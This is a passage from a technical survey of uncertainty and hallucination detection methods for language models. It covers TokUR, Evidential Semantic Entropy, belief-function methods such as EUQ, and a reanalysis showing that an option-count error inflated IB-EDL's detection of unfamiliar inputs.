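| Semantic entropy | 50.6 / 55.6 | 47.3 / 62.9 | 46.3 / 67.7 |
| Log-likelihood | 69.0 / 72.2 | 55.4 / 55.4 | 53.8 / 52.8 |
| Self-certainty | 73.4 / 80.6 | 71.2 / 76.4 | 71.9 / 76.7 |
| DeepConf | 75.7 / 83.3 | 71.8 / 71.9 | 71.7 / 73.1 |
| TokUR, total uncertainty | 75.1 / 81.0 | 80.6 / 82.5 | 83.6 / 85.3 |

TokUR was clearly best on the harder problems and slightly behind DeepConf, another token-level confidence score, on GSM8K. Because TokUR sums uncertainty over tokens, longer solutions get higher scores. Models often write more when they struggle, and the comparison doesn't include length alone as a baseline. Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty made little difference. For the larger model on MATH500, the total, aleatoric and epistemic scores had AUROCs of 82.5%, 82.4% and 82.9%.

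Semantic entropy probably does poorly on mathematics because it relies on an NLI model designed to compare sentences to judge whether two multi-step solutions mean the same thing. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid this by having a strong language model extract a short answer from each sample before grouping the samples. Other uses of semantic entropy for reasoning should include this step, since two correct solutions can reach the same result by different steps.

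Results on a recent commercial model are also weak. *BEAR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about images in two languages, tests six probability-based scores on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Maximum probability had an AUROC of 0.64 and maximum entropy 0.60. The scores that average over the answer, along with log-likelihood and perplexity, were between 0.48 and 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

Good results on one dataset are weak evidence of good results on another. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), SelfCheck-NLI, which checks an answer against other samples, had an AUROC of 83.6% on TriviaQA with Qwen3 8B. Its average over 17 datasets was 62.5%, and on a set of programming problems it fell to 50.8%. In *HARP*, sampling did much better than a token score on TyDiQA, where semantic entropy reached 68.6% and perplexity 30.5%. The low perplexity score means that answers to which Qwen2.5 7B assigned higher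 probability were more often wrong.

Some comparisons are too small to rank methods. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested four detectors on 200 TriviaQA questions with two 3-billion-parameter models. Semantic entropy had the lowest AUROC with Llama 3.2 (0.691) and the highest with Qwen2.5 (0.892). But the models answered only 12 and 5 questions correctly. With so few correct answers, ranking one of them differently can change the AUROC noticeably, and the paper found no statistically distinguishable winner for either model.

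### Cost, access and coverage

The table compares the methods for a single question. Evidential Semantic Entropy applies belief functions to groups of sampled answers, so it needs about as much compute as the sampling methods.

| Method | Access needed | Passes or answers | Other cost | What it detects | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy or log-probability | Token probabilities | One answer | Almost none | Hesitation between tokens | Confident errors; takes varied wording for doubt |
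| LogTokU | Raw logits | One answer | Almost none | Tokens with weak support | Errors with large logits; false claims in the prompt |
| Evidential fine-tuning | Weights and labelled data | One pass | Training | Risky choices from a fixed list | Little tested on free text |
| ETN | Logits, hidden states and a few hundred labels | One pass | Light training | Questions like those the model got wrong | Needs a fixed list of answers |
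| Probe for correctness | Hidden states and labelled answers | One answer | Light training | Errors like those in its labels, including consistent ones | Unfamiliar kinds of error |
| Semantic entropy | Text; probabilities optional | About 10 answers | NLI comparisons | Answers that differ in meaning | Consistent errors; takes several right answers for doubt |
| Spectral Uncertainty | Text and a second model | Up to 100 answers | Rewritten questions and answer vectors | Ambiguity separately from lack of knowledge | Errors repeated for every version of the question |
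| TokUR | Weights | One answer, scored by several perturbed copies | No training | Tokens whose predictions are uncertain or change with the weights | Confident errors that survive the noise |

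## Belief functions over sampled answers and internal features

Some evidential methods use the mass functions of Dempster–Shafer theory instead of a Dirichlet distribution. Researchers have recently built these functions from sampled answers and from the features in a network's last layer. The method based on sampled answers improves on semantic entropy slightly but fairly consistently. Researchers report larger gains for the feature-based methods, but only for models that answer questions about images, and the wording of the test questions may explain part of those gains.

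### Mass functions

A mass function can assign belief to a set of outcomes without dividing it among its members, and mass on the full set represents ignorance.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example of a light bulb that is either on or off. A probability of 0.5 for each state could mean that the bulb is on half the time or that nobody has looked. A mass function puts 0.5 on each state in one case and 1 on the set {on, off} in the other. Three observers might report these masses:

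| Observer | On | Off | On or off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Dempster's rule combines two reports by multiplying each mass in one by each mass in the other. Each product goes to the outcomes shared by the two sets that those masses were assigned to. If the sets share none, the product counts as conflict. The conflict between observers 1 and 2 is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.18, and between observers 2 and 3 it is 0.50. The rule then drops the conflict and rescales the rest to sum to 1, which gives observers 1 and 2 a joint report of 0.66 for on, 0.22 for off and 0.12 for either.

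Splitting each set's mass equally among its members converts a mass function into ordinary probabilities, called pignistic probabilities. For observer 1, these are 0.55 for on and 0.45 for off.

### Evidential Semantic Entropy

Semantic entropy rescales the probabilities of the sampled meanings so that they sum to 1. This discards the probability of every answer that did not appear in the sample. Evidential Semantic Entropy (EVSE), introduced by Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, keeps that probability and treats it as ignorance:

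1. Sample several short answers and calculate the probability of each different wording.
2. Use an NLI model to group answers that entail each other. Also note where one group entails another but not the reverse.
3. List the separate meanings that the groups cover, and add one element for all other answers.
4. Give each group the total probability of its wordings. Give the remaining probability to the full set.
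5. Split each mass equally among the members of its set and calculate the entropy of the result.

In the paper's example, a model has to say whose coronation William Walton's march "Crown Imperial" was for. The sampled answers are "george vi" in two spellings, with a total probability of 0.5, and "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii", with 0.1 each. "Queen elizabeth" could mean Elizabeth II or another queen of that name, so its mass goes to a set containing both, which represents partial ignorance. The unobserved 0.2 goes to the set of all five elements, which represents total ignorance.

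| Meaning | Own mass | From "queen elizabeth" | From unobserved answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George VI | 0.50 | – | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Elizabeth II | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Another Queen Elizabeth | – | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Edward VIII | 0.10 | – | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Anything else | – | – | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The entropy is 1.83 bits. (EVSE uses base-2 logarithms.) If every sampled answer were half as probable, the unobserved probability would be 0.6 and EVSE would rise to 2.20 bits. Ordinary semantic entropy would be 1.55 bits in both cases, because rescaling removes the difference. (The paper prints 2 for this figure, which does not match its own probabilities.)

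An answer's probability must include the probability of the token that ends it. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda, 2025) shows why with the answers "vatican" and "vatican city". A model starts with "vatican" 80% of the time, then stops in 60% of those cases and adds "city" in the rest. The two answers have probabilities of 0.48 and 0.32, which leaves 0.2 unobserved. Without the end token, "vatican" would get the full 0.8, and the two probabilities would add up to 1.12.

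### When every sample agrees

EVSE is most useful when semantic entropy is zero. Suppose all the samples for "What is the capital of Australia?" mean Canberra, but their different wordings have a total probability of 0.4. Semantic entropy is 0, while EVSE puts 0.4 on Canberra and 0.6 on the set {Canberra, anything else}, which gives pignistic probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and an entropy of 0.88 bits. If the wordings had a total probability of 0.95, the entropy would be 0.17 bits.

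Two TriviaQA questions put to Falcon 40B show the effect. Asked who created Sergeant Cuff, the model answered Charles Dickens instead of Wilkie Collins. Asked for the measure of how much light a heavenly body reflects, it correctly answered albedo. Semantic entropy was 0 for both answers, but EVSE was 0.47 bits for the wrong answer and 0.28 for the right one, because the unobserved probability was 0.20 for the former and 0.10 for the latter.

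However, unobserved probability includes unsampled wordings of the meaning already found, so not all of it is doubt. If the missing 0.6 in the Canberra example all belonged to other cities, five random samples would all be Canberra only about 1% of the time. Their agreement therefore suggests that much of the missing probability belongs to Canberra too. EVSE doesn't use this agreement and always gives half of the missing probability to "anything else".

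When all the samples have the same meaning, EVSE depends only on how much probability their wordings cover, and it cannot exceed 1 bit however little they cover. With a single sample, EVSE ranks answers in the same order as their probability, so the belief function adds nothing to the ranking.

Longer answers leave more of the probability unobserved. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a 20-token answer has a probability of about 0.01. Five such answers would leave about 94% of the probability unobserved, even if every possible wording meant the same thing. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues therefore restrict the method to short answers. The usual length correction would not help, because the corrected probabilities no longer sum to 1. EVSE also requires token probabilities, so it does not work with services that return only text.

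### Gains over semantic entropy

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested EVSE on base and instruction-tuned versions of five models: Llama 2 7B and 13B, Falcon 7B and 40B, and Mistral 7B. They used 500 questions from each of four datasets, with five samples per question, and GPT-4o mini marked the answers. SVAMP contains arithmetic word problems, and the other three contain factual questions. The table gives AUROCs in percent for predicting errors, averaged over the ten models. Kernel language entropy uses graded similarities between answers, as Spectral Uncertainty does.

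| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy | Unobserved probability alone | EVSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 72.1 | 73.5 | 70.9 | 74.0 |
| SQuAD | 74.1 | 74.7 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| SVAMP | 82.1 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 84.1 |
| TriviaQA | 81.4 | 81.8 | 77.4 | 82.9 |

EVSE beat semantic entropy in 37 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 1.8 points. The differences ranged from −0.8 to +5.1. Most are smaller than the margin of error for a single result, which is about ±2 to ±4 points, so the evidence for a gain is that the differences consistently favor EVSE. The paper's significance test overstates the certainty because it treats the 40 results as independent, although they come from only four sets of questions and several closely related models. A small real gain is still likely.

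The unobserved probability alone, which needs no NLI model, did nearly as well as semantic entropy on the base models, averaging 78.0% against 78.2%. The gap was wider on the instruction-tuned models, at 73.1% against 76.7%. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning makes a model's probabilities less reliable. On the tuned models, EVSE still scored 1.7 points higher than semantic entropy, but its advantage over kernel language entropy was not statistically significant.

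*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* describes another way to account for answers outside the sample, a correction to semantic entropy that estimates the total number of possible meanings. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, fine-tune several LoRA adapters and give each answer a range of probabilities. The lower limit is the smallest probability that any adapter gives the answer. The upper limit also includes the probability of answers that the search did not generate, because any of them might have the same meaning. This avoids the equal split in EVSE but requires training several adapters. On questions with supporting passages, the method was up to 19 percentage points more accurate than semantic entropy and Laplace-LoRA when all three answered the same share of questions.

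### Evidence for and against each token

The feature-based methods need neither sampling nor training. A network calculates its logits from a vector of features z_i. The logit for token j is the sum of the contributions z_i × w_ij, where w_ij is a weight, plus a constant that is usually close to zero. Thierry Denœux showed in 2019 that one can treat each contribution as a separate piece of evidence. A positive contribution supports the token, and a negative one supports the set of all other tokens.

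Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict*, applied this idea to models that take images and text as input. Evidential Uncertainty Quantification (EUQ), the 2026 method from the same group, adds a measure of ignorance. For each generated token:

1. Subtract each feature's average weight over the whole vocabulary from its weights. This makes the contributions relative to other tokens.
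2. Adjust the contributions so that the total evidence is as small as the logits allow. The result is e_ij, the evidence from feature i about token j.
3. Add up the positive e_ij for each token to get its support, e_j⁺. Add up the sizes of the negative ones to get its opposition, e_j⁻.
4. Put a mass of 1 − exp(−e_j⁺) on token j, and a mass of 1 − exp(−e_j⁻) on all the other tokens as a set. In each case the rest goes to the whole vocabulary.
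5. Combine all the supporting masses with Dempster's rule, and do the same with all the opposing masses. Conflict is the disagreement between the two results.

With J tokens in the vocabulary, the formulas are

s_j = (exp(e_j⁺) − 1) / (Σ_l exp(e_l⁺) − J + 1)

o_j = 1 − exp(−e_j⁻) / (1 − Π_l (1 − exp(−e_l⁻)))

conflict = Σ_j s_j × o_j

ignorance = Σ_j exp(−e_j⁻)

Here s_j is the combined support for token j, and o_j is the combined opposition to it. Conflict is high when the same token has a lot of both. Ignorance is high when the features rule out few tokens. Ignorance can be as large as J, so it is not comparable between models with different vocabularies.

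The table shows a model with two features and two tokens, "yes" and "no". Each contribution to "no" is the opposite of the contribution to "yes", and the example leaves out the adjustment in step 2.

| Contributions to "yes" | Probability of "yes" | Conflict | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 1.37 |
| +2 and −1 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| +10 and −9 | 0.88 | 0.39 | <0.01 |

All three rows have the same logits, so entropy and LogTokU would each give them identical scores. To score a whole answer, the 2025 method takes the highest conflict of any token, while EUQ averages each measure over the tokens.

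For the adjustment in step 2, the derivation in the 2026 paper subtracts a baseline that depends on each feature's average value over the answer. The final formula in both papers uses the feature's current value instead. The term z_i × w_ij then cancels out of e_ij, which removes the link between a particular feature and a particular token. The same happens with the derivation's version when the answer has only one token, because the average and current values are identical. Anyone implementing either method should check it against the published code.

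### Conflict as a sign of visual hallucination

For the 2025 method, Huang and colleagues built PRE-HAL, a set of multiple-choice questions about images that test perception and reasoning. They counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. The table gives AUROCs for detecting hallucinations. Self-consistency measures how often repeated samples agree.

| Model | Conflict | Answer length | Semantic entropy | Self-consistency | Sum of log-probabilities |
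|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

The paper reports gains of 4 to 10 points over the best method that needs only one answer, which was answer length in every case. The two sampling methods beat conflict on two of the three models.

The last column suggests a more serious problem, which is that the sum of log-probabilities may outperform conflict without using belief functions. Its AUROCs are all well below 0.5, although a high log-probability should mean a reliable answer, so the paper probably used the wrong sign. With the sign reversed, the AUROCs are 0.76, 0.66 and 0.75, which is far better than conflict on two models and almost equal to it on the third.

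### Which errors each measure flags

Huang and colleagues tested EUQ in 2026 on four models with up to 8 billion parameters: DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and MoF. They used four kinds of difficult input, including jailbreaks designed to make a model produce harmful content or misread an image, adversarial images with small changes that mislead the model, and out-of-distribution images with heavy corruption or an unusual artistic style. HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in a model's hidden states. The table gives AUROCs for separating wrong answers from right ones, averaged over the four models.

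| Input | Semantic entropy | Token entropy | HiddenDetect | Conflict | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination questions | 0.629 | 0.742 | 0.703 | 0.761 | 0.657 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.668 | 0.722 | 0.752 | 0.757 | 0.665 |
| Adversarial images | 0.636 | 0.674 | 0.678 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Out-of-distribution images | 0.561 | 0.666 | 0.694 | 0.894 | 0.948 |

Conflict averaged 0.812 and ignorance 0.783, compared with 0.707 for the best baseline. Computing conflict took about a thousandth of a second per example, while semantic entropy took 0.9 seconds. The paper concludes that conflict is the better sign of hallucination, while ignorance is the better sign of failure on out-of-distribution images.

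The large gains are all on adversarial and out-of-distribution images, where the test is flawed. For adversarial images, the question is whether the image shows its true label, and for out-of-distribution images, whether the true caption matches the image. The right answer is therefore always "yes" and every error is a "no", so a detector that flagged the word "no" would have an AUROC of 1.

Conflict and ignorance are computed from the features that produce the answer, so they may differ between "yes" and "no" regardless of what the model knows. Entropy is less likely to separate the two answers this way, because it is the same for a 90% "yes" as for a 90% "no". On out-of-distribution images, ignorance had an AUROC of at least 0.997 for three of the four models. These near-perfect results could come from detecting whether the answer was "yes" or "no". Adding questions whose right answer is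 "no" would show how much of the advantage over entropy remains.

The link between conflict and hallucination also varies between the two hallucination datasets, one about which objects are in an image and the other about how objects relate to each other. Averaged over the four models, conflict scored 0.89 on objects and 0.57 on relations, while ignorance scored 0.81 and 0.67. Ignorance was better on average at detecting hallucinated relations, although its lead on one model was negligible.

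Most of the advantage disappeared on the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. Conflict averaged 0.737, HiddenDetect 0.728, token entropy 0.720 and ignorance 0.701. On out-of-distribution images, conflict scored 0.731 and ignorance 0.714, whereas ignorance had scored higher than conflict in the smaller models. Conflict kept a lead on hallucination questions, with 0.817 against 0.783 for token entropy.

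### How the assumptions differ from those of a Dirichlet

Subjective logic, which underlies the Dirichlet methods, allows mass only on single classes and on the full set. With three classes, that gives four masses, while a general mass function allows seven, one for each non-empty subset. EVSE uses the additional subsets for vague answers, and EUQ uses them for evidence against a token.

| Method | Evidence | Ignorance | Main assumption |
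|---|---|---|---|
| LogTokU | Size of the top logits | Low average logit | The overall level of the logits reflects familiarity |
| Evidential fine-tuning | Outputs trained to act as evidence | Low total strength | The loss teaches a meaningful amount of evidence |
| EVSE | Probability of the sampled answers | Probability of all other answers | The model's probabilities are informative |
| EUQ | Contributions of features to each token | Little evidence against tokens | Each feature is an independent source |

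The ignorance in EVSE reflects how few answers were sampled, so it shrinks as the number of samples grows, even if the model knows nothing about the subject of the question. How often a question appeared in training can affect this ignorance only through the answer probabilities. EVSE therefore improves an estimate of the model's total uncertainty, but it does not measure how much evidence the model has about the question, which is what a Dirichlet's total strength is supposed to represent.

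EUQ uses information that the probabilities don't contain. It first subtracts the average weight over the vocabulary, so adding a constant to every logit has no effect on it, which avoids the main objection to LogTokU. However, the split into features is partly arbitrary. Mixing the last layer's features and changing the weights to compensate leaves every logit unchanged. In the earlier table, this could turn contributions of +2 and −1 into +1 and 0, reducing the conflict from 0.26 to 0. Two networks that always give identical answers can therefore have different conflict and ignorance. Training may still produce features for which the split is meaningful, but only experiments can show whether it does.

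### Tests on text alone

The 2026 paper states that EUQ can be applied to ordinary language models, since they have the same kind of final layer. Its only experiment with a single type of input used LeNet, a small image classifier. With clothing images as the unfamiliar inputs, ignorance had an AUROC of 0.995 both for networks trained on digits and for networks trained on traffic signs, compared with 0.985 and 0.969, respectively, for an ensemble of five networks. A literature search in December 2026 found no test of either feature-based method on a text-only language model.

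Text-only methods that use belief functions get their evidence from other sources. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) builds a mass function from each retrieved passage, so an irrelevant passage adds ignorance instead of support for a made-up answer. *Random-Set Large Language Models* (Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) fine-tunes a model to output belief in 8,000 groups of similar tokens as well as in each single token. When completing "Joe likes to play", the model can put all its mass on the set {baseball, basketball} when it lacks evidence for which is right, or half on each word when both are right.

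Mubashar and colleagues measured uncertainty by the width of the range of probabilities that the masses allow for the chosen token. When they paired stories with the wrong questions, the average width for Llama 2 rose from 0.13 to 0.28, and the entropy of an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 2 rose from 0.39 to 0.90. The two increases were about the same size relative to how much each measure varied between questions. They did not compare their method with other uncertainty scores.

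Testing EUQ on text would take little computation, because an open model already provides the features and weights. The correct answers should vary across questions, so that a high AUROC cannot come from detecting a particular word. Useful baselines would be token entropy, the answer's log-probability with the correct sign, and the EUQ score computed after randomly mixing the same model's features. If mixing the features does not lower the AUROC, the original features are no better as pieces of evidence than random mixtures of them.

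## Checking claims that vacuity detects unfamiliar inputs

If vacuity measures ignorance, it should be higher on questions unlike those a model was tuned on. Li and colleagues tested this with IB-EDL, their method of evidential fine-tuning. They tuned Llama 3 8B on OpenBookQA, then compared its vacuity on OpenBookQA's test questions and on three other datasets. The AUROC, here the chance that a question from the other dataset has higher vacuity than one from OpenBookQA, ranged from 0.85 to 0.95. A 2026 re-examination found that most of this separation came from a wrong setting in the code.

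### The published results

The table gives the published AUROCs for Llama 3 8B, including a later test on mathematics questions from MMLU.

| Method and score | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, maximum probability | 0.631 | 0.581 | 0.644 | 0.914 |
| Plain EDL, vacuity | 0.790 | 0.748 | 0.776 | 0.929 |
| VID, vacuity | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.844 | 0.666 |
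| IB-EDL, vacuity | 0.926 | 0.948 | 0.855 | 0.936 |

OpenBookQA and both ARC sets contain school-science questions, while the mathematics set includes abstract algebra. Mathematics should therefore be the easiest to recognise as unfamiliar, and with ordinary fine-tuning it was. But IB-EDL's vacuity separated ARC-Easy slightly better than mathematics, and VID's separated it 23 points better.

### A fifth option that did not exist

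McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, reran the released code and wrote an independent version, but the independent version did not reproduce the published AUROCs. The released code scored OpenBookQA with four answer options but both ARC sets with five. Of the 7,787 ARC questions, 7,750 (99.5%) have four options, 22 have three and 15 have five. The five-option setting apparently began in the code for Laplace-LoRA, and the developers of IB-EDL and C-LoRA, another uncertainty method, carried it over.

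Vacuity is K divided by total strength, so this setting alone raises it. With a strength of 20, going from four options to five raises vacuity from 0.20 to 0.25. In the released code, the letter E also adds its own alpha of at least 1 to the strength, which makes the increase smaller. If the model has no evidence for E, E's alpha is 1 and vacuity is 5/21, or 0.24. Vacuity would stay at 0.20 only if E had an alpha of 5, the average of the other four letters.

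The table shows vacuity's AUROC in the authors' code with five options for the unfamiliar questions and with four.

| Dataset | Plain EDL: five | Plain EDL: four | IB-EDL: five | IB-EDL: four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.866 | 0.601 | 0.967 | 0.670 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.855 | 0.546 | 0.961 | 0.596 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.873 | 0.650 | 0.941 | 0.597 |
| MMLU mathematics | 0.951 | 0.918 | 0.979 | 0.865 |

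For IB-EDL on ARC-Easy, the AUPR fell from 0.943 to 0.238, close to the 0.174 that random scores would give.

The CommonsenseQA and mathematics rows need some care. CommonsenseQA has five options, so its setting was correct but did not match OpenBookQA's. To compare it at four options, McNamara removed the questions whose right answer was E, which also changed the test set. The mathematics questions have four options and the original code scored them that way, so the five-option figures come only from an experiment to see how much a mismatch would matter.

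The drops on ARC are exact for the models tested, because McNamara rescored the same questions with the same trained models. The corrected levels are less certain because each comes from a single training run. On mathematics with four options, IB-EDL scored 0.865 in the original code and 0.723 in the independent version. Correcting the count also lowered IB-EDL's AUROC on ARC-Easy from 0.985 to 0.406 with Qwen3.5 9B, so the effect is not specific to Llama.

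### Why one extra option matters so much

McNamara proves two propositions about changing K. The first covers adding m classes with no evidence to every question, familiar or not. A vacuity of u then becomes

u × (K + m) / (K + m × u)

This expression always rises with u, so the questions stay in the same order. AUROC and AUPR depend only on that order, so neither changes. For example, vacuities of 0.20 and 0.40 with four options become 0.24 and 0.45 with five.

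The second proposition covers raising K only for the unfamiliar questions while total strength stays the same. Raising K from four options to five multiplies the vacuity of every unfamiliar question by 1.25. The effect on AUROC depends on how close together the vacuities are. In the table below, the familiar and unfamiliar questions start with the same four vacuities, so AUROC starts at 0.5.

| Vacuities in both groups | Unfamiliar group after the change | New AUROC |
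|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26, 0.28, 0.29 | 1 |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.06, 0.13, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.625 |

McNamara's independent version of IB-EDL gave results much like those in the first row. Multiplying the ARC-Easy vacuities by 1.25 raised the AUROC from 0.545 to 0.972. This means that in 97% of pairs, the OpenBookQA question had a vacuity less than 1.25 times that of the ARC-Easy question. The same multiplication gave plain EDL an AUROC of only 0.840. IB-EDL's penalty on large logits probably keeps its vacuities in a narrower range, which would make IB-EDL look like the better detector whenever the unfamiliar set has the larger K.

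Another experiment with plain EDL illustrates both propositions. With four options, EDL's AUROC on ARC-Challenge was 0.581. Adding one to four empty classes to both datasets left it at 0.581. Adding them to ARC-Challenge alone raised it to 0.851 with one empty class, 0.898 with two, 0.914 with three and 0.926 with four.

### Normalised entropy does not fix it

Dividing entropy by its maximum, ln K, puts both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, but scores with different K are still not comparable because the extra class changes the probabilities.

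Suppose the alphas for four letters are 17, 1, 1 and 1. The top probability is 0.85 and the normalised entropy is 0.42. Adding a fifth option, E, with an alpha of 1 lowers the top probability to 0.81 and raises the normalised entropy to 0.47, although it adds no information about the question. In the IB-EDL code, normalised entropy had an AUROC of 0.906 on ARC-Easy with five options and 0.595 with four. The AUROC of maximum probability fell by a similar amount, from 0.933 to 0.595.

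In McNamara's independent version, the mismatch on ARC changes only the K in the vacuity formula, so normalised entropy does not change. A developer who tested only this case could wrongly conclude that normalising is enough. The reliable correction is to use the same K for both datasets.

### Which of IB-EDL's results still stand

This error does not undermine IB-EDL's main calibration results, because measuring calibration within one dataset does not require comparing different values of K. In McNamara's two versions, IB-EDL's ECE on OpenBookQA was 3.1 and 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.3 and 4.1 for plain EDL.

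The published calibration results on unfamiliar datasets are weaker evidence because Li and colleagues used a different value of their optional correction ζ for each test set. After tuning on OpenBookQA, IB-EDL had an ECE of 4.7 points on ARC-Challenge, 5.0 on ARC-Easy and 4.5 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 18.0, 9.6 and 27.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. The values of ζ were −1, 3 and −5, respectively. A developer without labels for the unfamiliar questions would not know which value to use.

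McNamara argues that comparisons between methods also remain valid, because each study used the same setting for all its methods. But the same setting can affect methods differently. With five options, IB-EDL beat plain EDL on all four datasets in the authors' code. With four options, plain EDL did better on CommonsenseQA and mathematics.

Comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning are even less reliable. A softmax model can give the letter E almost no probability, whereas an evidential model must give it an alpha of at least 1, so the extra option helped the evidential methods more. IB-EDL's published lead over ordinary fine-tuning was 21 to 37 points on the two ARC sets and CommonsenseQA. Its corrected AUROCs are 0.670, 0.596 and 0.597, close to the 0.631, 0.581 and 0.644 for ordinary fine-tuning in the original table. The large lead has almost disappeared, and the small differences mean little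 because the figures come from different training runs.

On mathematics, vacuity detected the change of subject after the correction, but so did maximum probability. For plain EDL, the two measures scored within 0.01 of each other in every corrected test. For IB-EDL, vacuity did worse than maximum probability, scoring 0.865 against 0.914 in the authors' code and 0.723 against 0.870 in the independent version.

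### What counts as unfamiliar

A corrected AUROC near 0.5 on ARC-Easy is not necessarily a failure. After tuning on OpenBookQA, Li and colleagues' model correctly answered 89% of OpenBookQA questions and 88% of ARC-Easy questions. If the model's knowledge of both kinds of material is equally good, a measure of ignorance should give them similar scores. Qwen's AUROC of 0.406 means that ARC-Easy questions usually had lower vacuity than OpenBookQA questions, perhaps because they were easier.

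Researchers therefore distinguish degrees of unfamiliarity. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) call data near-OOD if it comes from the same domain but belongs to new classes. For a model that recognises requests to transfer money, a question about an account balance is near-OOD. For a model that judges the sentiment of film reviews, a question about the first American in space is far-OOD. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026) uses four levels, from new classes in the same category to meaningless generated text.

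These definitions fit multiple-choice questions poorly. The classes are the letters A to D, whose meaning changes with every question, so a new dataset brings no new classes. McNamara suggests treating a change of format, such as five options instead of four, as a separate kind of shift. It is also hard to know what is new to a language model. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the training text is so large that researchers can't easily say what it leaves out. A question can be missing from the fine-tuning data but common in the original training data.

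A classifier can be confident about a clearly unfamiliar input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier's uncertainty is about which label to choose, not whether the input resembles its training data. A network trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat if the aeroplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. A familiar kind of photograph can also produce high uncertainty if several labels are correct.

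They also trained BART, a text model, to classify how two sentences relate. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. A threshold on its uncertainty scores that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted more than 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets. One of them, SNLI, uses the same task with different sentences, so accepting its examples is not always a mistake.

Comparing inputs directly may be a better way to recognise unfamiliar text. Liu, Zhan and colleagues measured the cosine distance between the internal representations of new and familiar texts in unmodified LLaMA models. This distance gave AUROCs of at least 0.99 on far-OOD data and 0.89 to 0.98 on near-OOD data, where maximum probability gave only 0.58 to 0.82. Differences in length or format between datasets may explain part of the success on far-OOD data.

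*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the probability of a text under the fine-tuned model with its probability under the original model. Fine-tuning should raise the probability of text resembling the fine-tuning data more than that of other text. The method needs both models but no further training.

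### Shen's argument that evidential training does not measure ignorance

Matching K makes a comparison fair, but it does not show what vacuity measures. Shen and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual evidential losses cannot train a network to estimate epistemic uncertainty, because the amount of evidence they train it to output does not change with more data.

Many of these losses reward the network for matching a target Dirichlet with ν units of evidence for the labelled class and none for the others. Here ν is 1/λ, where λ is the weight of the penalty on evidence. If similar inputs have different labels, the best output is a compromise:

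alpha_k = 1 + ν × p_k

where p_k is the true probability of class k for that input. The total strength is K + ν for every input and any number of training examples. With four classes and λ = 0.01, the total is 104. If one class is certain, the best alphas are (101, 1, 1, 1). If two classes are equally likely, they are (51, 51, 1, 1). The vacuity is 0.04 in both cases, and a developer who sets λ to 0.1 instead raises it to 0.29.

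Shen and colleagues checked this by training image classifiers on samples of different sizes. Accuracy rose with more data, but the average mutual information on test images stayed almost constant when it should have fallen towards zero. The aleatoric score changed with λ, although it should depend only on the data.

The formula assumes a penalty on all evidence, so it does not apply exactly to every evidential method. Sensoy and colleagues' penalty excludes evidence for the correct class, and IB-EDL penalises the logits. The point about sample size applies to these methods too because, as Wang also argues, repeating examples does not move the minimum of such a loss.

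Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential networks work more like energy-based detectors, which learn to make ln Σ exp(z_k) large for familiar inputs and small for unfamiliar ones. In their tests on CIFAR-10 images, a smaller λ, which trains the network to output more evidence on the training data, always improved detection of other kinds of image. But unless training includes unfamiliar examples, the loss sets no target for their strength. A low strength can be a useful warning, but it doesn't measure how much relevant data the model has seen.

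Their remedy is to distill several models trained on different subsets of the data. Disagreement among these models can shrink as the data grows. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) made a similar critique, which inspired this approach. But even a correct measure of epistemic uncertainty might detect unfamiliar inputs poorly. When Li, Lu and colleagues estimated it for a small image classifier, detection got worse as the training set grew, because uncertainty about the model's weights fell everywhere.

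### Replies to Shen

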